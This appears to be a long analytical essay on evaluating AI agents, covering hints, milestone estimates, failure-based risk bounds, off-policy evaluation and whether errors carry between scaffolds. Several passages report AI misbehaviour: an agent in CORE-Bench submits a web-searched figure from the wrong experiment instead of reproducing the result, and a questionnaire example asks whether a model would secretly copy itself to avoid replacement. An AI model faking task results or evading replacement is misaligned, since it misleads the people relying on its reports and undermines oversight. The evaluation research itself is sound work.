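In October 2026, two independent researchers put OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol in charge of two workers in Cairo, whom it directed by chat. It had to make as many USB desk lamps as it could on a budget of 7,000 Egyptian pounds, and it made only two. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) turned the record of this attempt into a simulation of the first two shifts, in which a language model plays the workers, the shops and the city. They ran agents in it with and without a one-page hint "left by a previous project manager".

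Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial without the hint and 9.2 with it. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 2.2 without it and 4.6 with it. The hint is a page that gives the agent places to buy parts, an electrician who can wire them, and a list of earlier managers' mistakes. It also includes a warning that phone stands, which hold the lamps up, are scarce. The page follows a plan that the researchers knew would produce nine lamps.

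A business that keeps notes from one project to the next could give its agent such a page, and 9.2 is the better estimate of what that agent would do in the simulation. The figure is much less informative about Sol in another city, where the addresses would be useless. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, lacking most of these facts would count as a real failure, since the facts help on only one task.

The hint may also have suited Sol better than Opus. Ahmed and Khalil revised it twice with Sol as the agent, and the last revision added advice about Sol's mistakes in an earlier version of the simulator. Opus might have gained more from a page about its own mistakes. Sol had only five trials in each condition, but luck is unlikely to explain a rise from 1.0 to 9.2.

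More general guidance can also help. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of administrative work in healthcare, agents did better when their prompts included guidance on the web portals as well as a description of the task. But guidance can be too general to help much. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tested six agents from the same 116 starting points in simulated household tasks where the order of actions matters. Adding the sentence "Consider possible dependencies among task requirements" changed success rates by between −2.8% and +5.2%. When the prompt also explained that a mug has to be heated before it goes on the table, one agent's success rate rose from 41.7% to 58.3% and another's from 20.8% to 32.1%. The strongest agent's rate fell from 89.7% to 85.3%, but that is a difference of about five starting points and could be chance.

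### Two methods for discounting help

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) addresses the harder problem of estimating an agent's chance of success without help. It proposes two methods for tasks on which an agent succeeds so rarely that an evaluator might see no success in hundreds of runs. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) restates both methods and tests them.

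The milestone method divides a task into $n$ stages that the agent must complete in order. For each stage, the evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state in which all earlier stages are complete, and runs it many times. If $M_i$ means that the agent has completed stage $i$, the estimate is

$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1} \mid M_i).$$

Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian version of this product, which also gives an upper limit when the agent never succeeds.

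The method needs much less computing than running the whole task repeatedly. Suppose a task has three stages and the agent passes each with probability 0.1, so it completes the task once in 1,000 runs on average. An evaluator who runs the whole task 300 times has about a 75% chance of seeing no successes. If the evaluator instead makes 100 attempts at each stage, about ten should succeed at each, and the product of the three success rates will typically be within about 50% of the true value.

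The second method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks where the agent can't get past a milestone. At every step, the model proposes $N$ possible actions. The evaluator sorts them by how probable the model considers them, and a human expert picks the first one that should make progress. If the expert picks the action in position $i$, the method charges $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits of help. The first action costs 1 bit, the second about 2.6 bits and the third about 3.6. After $k$ choices at positions $i_1, \dots, i_k$, the estimate of the agent's success rate alone is

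$$P(\text{task}) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}.$$

The fractions $1/2, 1/6, 1/12, \dots$ add up to 1, so they can serve as an advance guess at how often the right action is in each position. The guess is the same for every task.

### Why a discount for choices can be far too large

An evaluator who discounts a success for the expert's help can underestimate the agent's chance of succeeding alone by assuming that only the expert's choices would have worked. Suppose an expert helps an agent at five points, each time choosing one of four proposed actions. If the evaluator treats every choice as a one-in-four guess, the estimate is $(1/4)^5$, or 1 in 1,024. But if two of the four actions would have worked at each point, an agent choosing at random would get through all five with probability $(1/2)^5$, or 1 in 32. The evaluator's estimate is then too low by a factor of 32.

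Phuong and colleagues' formula gives an intermediate estimate. If two of the four actions work and their order is random, the discount at each choice averages about 0.32, and the estimate averages about 1 in 300. The formula is more accurate at steps where help matters most. If only one of the four actions works, the average discount is 0.20, fairly close to the correct 0.25. If all four work, the discount should be 1, but the formula never exceeds 1/2. Its largest errors are therefore on easy steps, and a long task may have dozens of them.

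The expert could avoid this by judging every proposal and recording how many would have worked. That takes more of the expert's time, and it still treats a bad action as fatal, although an agent might recover from one. The error could also go in the other direction, because an expert may choose the best of several workable actions, which would make the later steps easier than for an agent working alone.

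Bits are useful for comparing hints even without a formula that turns them into success rates. In Task 71 of InterCode, the researchers pointed GPT-4o to a file it had already found but not opened. If there were ten files to choose from, the hint was worth $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, and an agent opening files at random would have started with the right one a tenth of the time. A scaffold could replace this hint by making the agent open all ten. In general, replacing $b$ bits of help with trial and error takes about $2^b$ attempts, if the agent can recognise the one that worked. The hint about unused disk space in Task 70 is much harder to measure in bits, because nobody can list the ideas GPT-4o might have had instead.

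### Both methods gave estimates that were too low

Højmark and colleagues tested the two methods against complete runs on ten tasks. Each task had two to eight milestones, and each milestone depended on the result of the previous one. GPT-4o attempted six tasks, and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted four. The researchers ran the agent 100 times on each complete task and 100 times on each milestone. They started the later milestones from the agent's own successful runs of the earlier ones, whereas Phuong and colleagues had used a solution written by a person.

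They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run counted as a success only if the agent submitted the correct result for every milestone in the right order. The other method required only a correct final answer.

| Task | Complete runs, strict grading | Complete runs, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
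| Debug a script and use its output | 30% | 40% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Time to run to the Moon | 20% | 25% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Three linked number scripts | 72% | 76% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Gift-exchange puzzle | 38% | 48% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Follow clues through folders | 46% | 79% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Analyse a sales table | 73% | 95% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci number and two further steps | 27% | 29% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
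| Volumes of freon | 58% | 91% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

The milestone estimates were mostly accurate under strict grading, where the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimate was too low on all seven.

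The method misses runs in which the agent reaches the correct answer without submitting every milestone correctly in order. This happened in 33 of the 100 runs of the task with clues in folders. These successes belong to the term $(1-\pi)S_0$, which the milestone product leaves out. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks whose stages follow one another closely, which favours the method. They expect a larger error on work such as debugging a big program, where an agent can often fix the faults in any order.

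On most tasks, the milestone estimate was still within a factor of about two of the true rate. The exception was modifying a program twice, where the estimate was 0.1% and the true rate was 3%. The true rate is based on only three successes, but this was the only task in the set where success was rare, which is the case Phuong and colleagues designed the method for. The table is therefore much better evidence of how the method performs on moderately difficult tasks than on the tasks where evaluators need it.

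Expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates. The doubling task shows why. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved it 96% of the time, but the expert method estimated 0.4%. The formula gives this estimate when the expert accepts the model's first proposal eight times in a row, because $(1/2)^8$ is about 0.4%. Højmark and colleagues dropped failed runs from the average, and including them would have made the error larger. The sample was small, with three guided runs per task and 16 proposals at each step, but the error comes from the formula, so a larger sample would not remove it.

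Højmark and colleagues also argue that no formula could turn the total number of bits into a reliable success rate. Adding a trivial final step, such as printing a greeting, to an easy task with a low total barely changes the agent's success rate but raises the total by at least one bit. After enough trivial steps, the easy task has the same total as a hard one, so any formula based on the total would wrongly predict the same success rate for both.

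In a safety evaluation, an estimate that is too low is usually more dangerous than one that is too high, because it can make a model look unable to do something it occasionally does.

### Prepared states can also make a task look easier

The milestone product will be too high if prepared states are better than those an agent reaches by itself. A state prepared from a person's solution has tidy files and a short history, while an agent that has struggled through the same stages may have half-finished files, a crowded context window and little of its budget left.

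*LabOSBench* (2026) tests agents on simulated scientific instruments with and without help. In one mode, the simulator marks all earlier steps as complete and the agent attempts a single step. In the other, the agent must do the entire procedure from the beginning. According to *LabOSBench*, an agent that passes the separate steps but fails the whole procedure may have problems with planning, ordering, memory or recovery from errors.

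Such a gap can also arise simply because success rates multiply across subtasks. In *HealthAdminBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 89.7% of subtasks but only 51.9% of whole tasks in one setting. If a task had six subtasks and the agent failed them independently, an 89.7% success rate on each would give 52% overall. To find out whether long tasks cause additional failures, an evaluator has to compare the whole-task rate with the product of the subtask rates.

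The product is most trustworthy when a prepared state is identical to the state a successful agent would reach. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Every call to the model follows the same fixed strategy, so the correct position before each move is known. The paper estimates the success rate per move from a random sample of positions and finds that the error rate stays stable as the number of disks grows. Few practical tasks have a single correct state at every step.

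### What can forty failures certify?

Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models on a task called "Implement paper", which had four milestones. Each model failed all ten runs at every milestone. From these results, they calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance that a complete attempt would succeed.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked what the same forty failures say about an agent that can keep trying. An agent with success rates $p_1, \dots, p_4$ at the four milestones would fail all forty runs with probability

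$$\prod_{i=1}^{4} (1-p_i)^{10}.$$

Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, an evaluator can rule out any set of success rates that gives these 40 failures a probability below 2.5%. Among the remaining sets, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is highest when each has the same success rate $p$ and $(1-p)^{40} = 0.025$. This gives $p$ of about 8.8%, so the chance of passing all four is at most $p^4$, or about 1 in 16,600. The bound is this low because it multiplies four rates together; ten failures at a single milestone are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%.

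If the agent can make $B$ attempts, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt, what it can achieve depends on how much progress it loses when it fails.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row to complete the task. In $B$ attempts, such a run can end at $B-3$ points, so the chance of completing the task is at most $(B-3)p^4$. This bound keeps the chance below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends the limit to 185.

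If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total. At 8.8% per attempt, its chance of reaching four is about 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after eleven. The same forty failures are then enough to put the risk below 1% only for up to ten attempts.

Saving the agent's work after each milestone is a modest change to a scaffold, but in this example it shrinks the guarantee from 169 attempts to 10. The difference grows with the number of attempts. To show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing four milestones within a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed test runs if every failure resets the agent, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

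All these guarantees depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption: the success rates measured from prepared states must be at least as high as the agent's chances at the same milestones in real use, whatever has happened before. Evaluators can't check this from the test runs. The assumption can fail if the agent reaches different states by itself, improves between attempts, or gets a better scaffold that raises its success rate at a milestone above the tested one. The calculation also requires that no other route to the goal exists, but other routes made the milestone estimates of Højmark and colleagues too low.

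Multiplying the success rates for each milestone can underestimate the agent even more when the failures share a cause. Suppose the agent passes all four milestones if the user has installed a certain tool and fails all four otherwise, and one user in twenty installs it. The average success rate at each milestone is 5%, and multiplying the four rates gives 1 in 160,000, but the true chance that a user's agent completes the task is 1 in 20. GPT-4o's missing internet connection in Task 7 was this kind of cause. The agent would have failed every milestone that needed the connection until someone turned it on.

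### Benchmarks that give help in stages

Some benchmarks include hints to show how far an agent could get on a task it fails without them. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) does this for 40 tasks from professional security competitions. Without help, the agents solved only tasks that the fastest human team had finished within 11 minutes, while the hardest task had taken people almost 25 hours.

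Each Cybench task therefore has a second mode, which leads the agent through a series of questions. The early ones ask for intermediate findings, such as which file contains a weakness, and the last one asks for the solution to the task itself. The agent gets a limited number of steps and one answer per question, and remembers its earlier work. Zhang and colleagues define three scores:

- Unguided performance is whether the agent solves the task without the questions.
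- Subtask-guided performance is whether it answers the last question correctly after working through the others.
- Subtask performance is the fraction of questions it answers correctly.

The first two scores measure success at the same goal, so the difference between them measures the effect of the guidance on that task. It doesn't show how likely the agent was to think of the questions itself, and the questions contain a plan and sometimes more. In the paper's example, GPT-4o missed the second question, but the wording of the third contained the answer to the second. GPT-4o then answered the remaining questions correctly, so it scored 4 out of 5 on the subtasks and counted as a guided success. An evaluator who treated the five questions as independent tests would overlook this help.

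*The Agent's First Day* (2026) used different hints to find out why an agent failed a planning task in a simulated workplace. The agent had to derive population figures from images and then choose the best set of advertising channels.

| Help given | Checkpoint score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.31 |
| The correct population data | 0.62 |
| The right type of algorithm | 0.85 |

With the correct data from the first hint, the agent calculated properly but chose a poor algorithm. The second hint led it to use the right algorithm, but it applied this to its own incorrect data and its final answer was wrong, so it was not clearly closer to success. Each hint would have fixed the problem left in the other run, but only a run with both could show whether the agent had other problems.

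An evaluator can also withhold hints until the agent needs them. *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, takes its hints from complete walkthroughs. In one detective game, the agent received a hint only after 100 steps without reaching a new milestone. It reached one milestone in 1,000 turns without hints, and all of them within 758 turns with hints. This shows that the agent could follow a walkthrough's instructions. The number and content of the hints it needed matter more than the final score for estimating what it could do alone.

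The length of the shortest hint that makes an agent succeed is an unreliable measure of how close the agent is to succeeding without one. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gave a model pieces of a worked chain of reasoning. Between 36% and 50% of problems needed no hint, but success with one length of hint guaranteed success with the next on only 25% to 32% of problems. On the others, a longer piece sometimes turned a success into a failure. Some of this is probably luck, because a model that solves a problem half the time will succeed and fail irregularly at any length. *Hint Tuning* suggests that a few decisive steps matter more than length, and that additional steps can distract the model.

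Giving an agent the correct solution can lower its score. In *InnovatorBench* (2025), agents carry out research on language models. The reference solution raised their scores on designing loss functions and rewards, where finding an approach was a large part of the work, but lowered their scores on constructing, filtering and augmenting data. *InnovatorBench* attributes the drop to weak coding, since the agents tried to copy a method that they couldn't implement correctly. Without the solution, they might have chosen a simpler method that they could implement. A score with a hint is therefore not always an upper limit on what the agent could do without one.

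### Wrong suggestions

People who guide real agents will sometimes be mistaken. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such mistakes hurt agents' performance. For most of its six benchmarks, a language model read the task and its correct answer, then wrote a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as "I think you need to update" followed by the name of the wrong file. *XYEval* added the suggestion to the instructions and changed nothing else, so the task remained solvable.

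Scores fell in 29 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest fall was on Terminal-Bench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 90.0% to 75.5% and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 64.0%. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash on SWE-bench Pro, whose score rose from 61.5% to 63.0%.

Comparisons between models are less certain. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only about 6 points on Terminal-Bench, but Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the suggestions for Claude, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its own suggestions. Some suggestions may have been more misleading than others.

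To check that the content of the suggestions caused the losses, Wu and colleagues told three Gemini models exactly which suggestion was wrong. On Terminal-Bench, this reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's relative loss from 46.7% to 3.3%, while a general warning about misleading advice reduced it only to 18.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, all three models did 11% to 14% better than they had originally when told which suggestion was wrong. Being told that one line of thought is wrong is itself a hint, so this condition measures more than recovery from bad advice.

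When Wu and colleagues instructed agents always to follow the wrong suggestion on SWE-bench Verified, the agents still solved between 50% and 61% of the tasks, because they could run tests and correct themselves. But in failed runs, the agents usually began complying early, most often by accepting the suggestion as fact without examining it.

An agent that readily accepts suggestions may stick to a correct hint much more firmly than to the same idea of its own. In that case, $S_1$ measured with a hint is higher than the agent's success rate when it thinks of the idea itself, so multiplying $S_1$ by $\pi$ overestimates the success rate without hints.

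Wrong advice also reduces the value of standing guidance. In the experiment, wrong suggestions lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on Terminal-Bench from 67.4% without guidance to 36.0%. If correct suggestions would raise the score by 10 points, to 77.4%, then guidance that is correct a fraction $g$ of the time gives an average score of $77.4g + 36.0(1-g)$. This is higher than the score without guidance only if the suggestions are correct more than about 76% of the time. An evaluator who tests only correct hints will overestimate what an agent would do with an ordinary user's advice.

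### Three controls for an experiment with hints

The first control is an irrelevant hint with the same length and tone as the real one. It should arrive at the same point and leave the agent the same budget. An interruption might help a stuck agent whatever it contains, as Rodionov's bare reminder of the goal did on ARC-AGI-3. If the agent succeeds 50% of the time with the real hint, 30% with an irrelevant one and 20% with none, the hint's content accounts for 20 of the 30 points. The vague sentence about dependencies in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* served a similar purpose. It changed little, so the larger gains with the ordering example probably came from what the example explained.

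Giving an agent wrong hints shows whether it evaluates the advice it receives. Suppose two agents both succeed with a correct hint, but the first also follows wrong hints and fails, while the second tests wrong hints and rejects them. The second agent can recognise a good idea even if it rarely thinks of one, so a scaffold that generates many ideas and has the agent try each might bring its score without hints close to its score with them. With the same scaffold, the first agent would mostly follow bad ideas.

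The third control is to write the hint before anyone reads the run it is supposed to help. Someone who has read a failed transcript can aim the hint at the exact mistake, as the editors of resumed runs could. Automatic systems can do the same. In *JEF-Hinter* (2025), a model reads records of earlier runs, including errors and rewards, and writes a short hint about pitfalls, successful strategies and useful details of the interface. This is a reasonable way to build a better agent, since a company can collect such records from its own work, but estimating how the agent would do on unfamiliar tasks requires testing the hints on held-out tasks.

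## Can the errors of a similar agent be found in the current agent's runs?

Evaluators who rescore, edit or add hints to one agent's runs often want to draw conclusions about other agents. They must then assume that agents built on the same model make much the same errors.

There is a good case that reading enough transcripts of one agent should reveal most of the errors a similar agent would make. Two agents built on the same model share everything it learned in training, including its habits and the gaps in its knowledge. When GPT-4o read octal numbers as decimals in an InterCode puzzle, the mistake came from the model, and a new search tool or a larger memory would not obviously have prevented it. A modest change to the scaffold may also leave many steps of a run unchanged.

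The weak version of this claim is that the two agents share some errors, so the current agent's transcripts are a good place to look for the similar agent's problems. The strong version is that someone could list the similar agent's errors without running it, which also requires that the similar agent make few errors that the current agent doesn't make.

Meng and colleagues, who introduced the phrase "nearby agents", don't make the strong claim. They write that robust conclusions require counterfactual experiments, such as edited runs. They also want evaluators to test how "a family of agents and scaffolds" performs, which means running the other agents.

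### Estimating one agent's results from another agent's runs

The strong reading has a formal counterpart in reinforcement learning, off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one policy to estimate how well another would do. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

Suppose agent A has made $n$ runs and nobody has run agent B. In run $i$, agent A took actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$, each after a history $h_t$ of everything that had happened so far, and received a score $R_i$. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the probabilities with which the two agents would take an action, the run gets the weight

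$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_B(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_A(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

and the estimate of agent B's average score is

$$\hat V_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i.$$

The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel out of the weight because both agents face the same environment. To estimate how often agent B would make a particular error, an evaluator replaces $R_i$ with 1 if the run contains the error and 0 if it doesn't.

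For example, suppose agent A reads the documentation first in 20% of its runs and agent B would do so in 60%. Agent A's runs that begin with the documentation count three times as much ($0.6/0.2$), and its other runs count half as much ($0.4/0.8$). If agent A succeeds in 70% of the runs that begin with the documentation and 30% of the others, its own success rate is 38%, and the estimate for agent B is 54%. This assumes that the agents behave identically after the first step.

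The method requires overlap, meaning that agent A must at least sometimes do whatever agent B would do. When agent A rarely does what agent B often does, a few runs get very large weights and the estimate depends heavily on them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that the variance of the estimate grows with the mean squared weight and is worse when overlap is limited. A common rule of thumb is that $n$ weighted runs are about as informative as $n/m$ unweighted runs, where $m$ is the mean squared weight.

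Over a long run, even small differences between the agents at each step leave little usable data. Suppose each of 50 steps independently multiplies the mean squared weight by 1.1. Since $1.1^{50}$ is about 117, 10,000 runs of agent A are worth only about 85 runs of agent B. The factor is about 1.1 if, at each step, agent A chooses evenly between two actions and agent B chooses one of them 66% of the time. With a factor of 1.2 per step, the 10,000 runs would be worth about one run of agent B.

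Overlap fails when agent B has a tool that agent A lacks. If only agent B has a web browser, agent A never opens a web page, so no weighting of its runs can represent the runs in which agent B does. Suppose agent B would use the browser in 60% of its runs. Agent A's runs contain information only about the other 40%, and the formula counts the missing runs as zeros. An evaluator using it to count browsing errors would find none, however badly agent B browsed. Removing a tool causes less of a problem, because agent B could still do everything agent A did in the runs where agent A didn't use the tool.

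The evaluator also needs the probability of each recorded action under both agents. If the agents use the same model, the evaluator could in principle give the model each action twice, once after agent A's prompt and once after agent B's, and record the probability the model assigns to it each time. Companies that sell access to closed models often withhold these probabilities and the model's private reasoning. They have a commercial reason to do so, since detailed outputs make it easier for a competitor to train a copy.

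Researchers have proposed ways to do without the probabilities. *OTROPE* (2026) compares responses by meaning, so two differently worded answers can still count as overlapping. This should help when agents phrase the same step differently, but not when only one agent has a particular tool. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a simulator on the recorded runs and runs the new agent inside it. A simulator trained only on agent A's runs has no examples of what happens after an action that agent A never took, so it would be least reliable where agent B behaves differently.

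### How quickly do two runs separate?

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how soon a recorded run stops showing what a different agent would do. In the recorded runs, two small Qwen models used the same simple scaffold to try to fix software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Gonuguntla restored each run 30% or 70% of the way through and let the other model continue. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point.

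When the other model took over at the earlier point, its first action differed from the recorded one about three quarters of the time. On average, only 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps came before the two runs diverged. An evaluator who used the rest of the record to judge the new model would have judged it on situations it never reached.

Gonuguntla also tested whether records could predict the result of a switch. For each bug, the prediction was the new model's result when it had worked on that bug alone from the start. These predictions matched the real results 97% to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. In all five cases where either the prediction or the result was a success, the prediction was wrong. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of the five.

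Switching models is a bigger change than switching scaffolds, and these models solved at most 3% of the bugs, so the results don't show how much similar agents would differ. The control runs are more relevant. After the earlier point, the smaller model repeated an average of only 27% of its own recorded steps before diverging, and the larger one 74%, even though Gonuguntla had turned off random sampling. So a single transcript can be a poor guide even to what the same agent would do next time.

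### Errors that never appeared

An evaluator can get a better picture from many runs, but some errors will still be missing. If an agent makes an error with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is compatible with never seeing the error, at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

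If an error never appears in 50 runs, it may still occur in up to about 6% of runs. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without the error.

This limit applies to one error at a time, and an agent may have many rare ones. Suppose it can make 40 different errors, each in 1% of runs. About 24 of them will not appear in 50 runs, so a list made from the transcripts would include only about 16. Yet about a fifth of future runs will contain at least one of the missing errors.

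The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed, uses the number of errors that appear in exactly one run. In this example there would be about 12. Dividing 12 by the 50 runs gives 0.24, the expected number of new errors in the next run. An evaluator who keeps finding errors that appear only once should expect to find more new ones.

Both calculations apply only to more runs of the same agent on the same kind of task. They don't give an upper limit on how often a different agent makes the error. For example, GPT-5 running in Codex often reported to a user who didn't exist, and no number of runs in another scaffold could have given an upper limit on how often that would happen.

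A similar agent that gets further through a task reaches situations that the first agent never met, just as fixing an early error can expose a later one. In one task from CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents rerun the code behind published research, GPT-5.4 had to reproduce the accuracy of an image classifier. In the CORE-Agent scaffold, it found an empty data folder because the links to the data were broken. Instead of repairing the links, it searched the web for the published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. In the Codex and OpenCode scaffolds, the same model got as far as running the program, which crashed because a file path was too long. It fixed the crash both times. Someone who read only the CORE-Agent transcript would have no reason to expect that crash.

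In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found the same problem across the benchmark, with 15 faulty tasks and 20 that had shortcuts. They say these were hard to find earlier because weaker agents didn't get far enough to encounter them.

### CORE-Bench: different failures behind the same score

After correcting the benchmark, Nadgir and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in several scaffolds on its 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results in the two scaffolds differed on 12 tasks.

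These figures imply that Opus 4.5 failed seven tasks in each scaffold, but only one task in both. Two sets of seven tasks drawn at random would share 1.3 tasks on average, so knowing which tasks Opus failed in one scaffold did not help predict which it would fail in the other.

The scaffold may not be the only reason the results differ. Opus used extended reasoning in OpenCode but not in CORE-Agent, and each result comes from a single run per task. Two identical agents, each with an 82% chance of solving any given task, would also get different results on about 11 or 12 tasks by chance. But some tasks are probably harder than others, so repeated runs of one agent should fail on the same tasks more often than this calculation assumes, and differ on fewer tasks.

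The causes of failure are more informative. Both scaffolds ran all three models on all 39 tasks, which makes 117 runs each.

| Main cause of failure | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity or calculation | 0 | 14 |
| Ran out of time while trying repeated fixes | 8 | 3 |
| Gave up without an answer | 5 | 2 |
| Could not get the required software to work | 6 | 0 |
| Fell back on reading a figure or searching the web | 0 | 5 |
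| Rounding error | 0 | 2 |
| Ran out of time because a program was slow | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 26 |

The table allows a rough test of both readings. Of OpenCode's 20 failures, 13 had a cause that also appeared in CORE-Agent. Someone with only CORE-Agent's transcripts would have seen the causes of about two thirds of OpenCode's failures, which supports the weak reading. But only 5 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures had a cause that appeared in OpenCode. Someone with only OpenCode's transcripts would have seen no example of CORE-Agent's most common failure. The $3/n$ rule would have given an upper bound of about 2.6% on its rate in OpenCode, but the rate in CORE-Agent was 12%.

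The difference is probably smaller than it looks in the table. GPT-5.4 produced 19 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures, and it used less reasoning there than in OpenCode. GPT-5.5 assigned each failure one cause, but the same initial problem can end in different ways. In one CORE-Agent run, Opus 4.5 couldn't load a software package, so it used a simplified calculation and got the wrong value. This failure began with a software problem, as six of OpenCode's did, but an evaluator could just as well label it a wrong calculation.

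Some errors recurred in detail. One task required a result from a drug-sensitivity study that reported several similar numbers. GPT-5.4 computed them and picked the same wrong one in both CORE-Agent and Codex, but the right one in OpenCode.

The scaffolds also changed how the models worked. Opus 4.5 got its answer by looking at a picture of a figure in 62% of its runs in CORE-Agent, but in only 3% of its runs in Claude Code, which is one run across 39 tasks. An evaluator who tried to predict CORE-Agent's behaviour by reweighting the Claude Code runs would have to give that one run more than half of the total weight.

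In these transcripts, agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they found the cause of a problem in the original code and fixed it, but 67.8% of the time when they abandoned the code and wrote their own version. Nadgir and colleagues found nearly the same gap on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both strategies, so harder tasks alone don't explain it. But this is only a correlation. An agent may start rewriting only after its direct fixes have failed, and some models and scaffolds rewrite more often and are also worse in other ways. Nobody tested a rule against rewriting, so we can't conclude that one would raise the success rate by 27 points.

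### Broad descriptions carry over better than exact ones

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors that recurred even when both the model and the scaffold changed. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw worked on the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results and rejected both.

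Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five failures: poor judgement of what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to problems, reluctance to abandon a failing approach, poor use of resources, and forgetting instructions. They then repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and nearly all the failures appeared again.

This is good support for the weak reading, although it comes from one repeated project. But whether the failures recurred depends partly on how broadly they are described. The agents in OpenClaw used their resources badly by spending less than half of the $3,000, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent all of it in just over two days and had nearly 100 hours left with no money. Someone who had read the first logs would have been right to predict "poor use of resources" but wrong to predict that the new agent would leave money unspent. A scaffold that urged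 the agent to spend more would have made things worse.

The OpenClaw agents relied almost entirely on artificial or hand-picked examples. GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a real dataset of the kind the question called for, but its experiments were still too small to settle the question.

### From a bare model to an agent, and from one agent to another

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) offers a theoretical argument about which differences matter. It criticises inferring an agent's behaviour from its underlying model's answers to questions, which is a larger leap than inferring it from a similar agent's behaviour. A typical test describes a situation, such as an email saying that the model will be replaced tomorrow, and asks whether the model would secretly copy itself. A real agent would receive that email among lunch plans and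 a fire-safety policy, and would have to work out what it implied.

They describe four differences between answering such a question and acting as an agent. They apply to different degrees when we compare two agents.

| Difference | Does it apply between two agents? |
|---|---|
| Inputs: an agent receives long, messy information that its scaffold selects and arranges. | Yes. Scaffolds select and word information differently, and models often respond differently after small changes in wording. |
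| Outputs: an agent composes its own actions instead of choosing from a list of answers. | Only where the tools differ, since both agents compose their own actions. |
| Interaction: an agent acts many times and responds to the results. | Both agents do this, but small differences can grow over many steps. |
| Internal processing: a scaffold can add memory, planning and prompts that guide the model's reasoning. | Yes, if the scaffolds handle these differently, as the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses did. |

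Another of their objections is that a questionnaire depends on the model's answers matching what it would do. This doesn't apply to transcripts, which record what an agent did.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young extend part of the argument to pairs of agents. They note that changing the scaffold often changes an agent's measured abilities and behaviour, and that safety training in one scaffold may therefore not carry over to another. They call the evidence preliminary and the question open.

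The argument covers agents' tendencies and explicitly excludes their abilities. It gives us reason to doubt that errors such as stopping early, or trusting a figure without checking the numbers, will carry over to another agent, and the CORE-Bench results show how much such tendencies can change. The argument is less relevant to errors that come from a missing ability. GPT-4o couldn't break a cipher even after a hint named the right method, and a different prompt or memory seems unlikely to change that. We can therefore predict another agent's errors more confidently when they come from missing abilities than when they come from habits, if the transcripts let us distinguish the two.

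### Repairing a scaffold from its transcripts

Several systems now automatically use an agent's transcripts to build a better agent, which would be impossible if the transcripts contained nothing about similar agents. These systems are therefore some evidence that transcripts do contain such information, provided that the improvement appears on tasks the systems didn't use.

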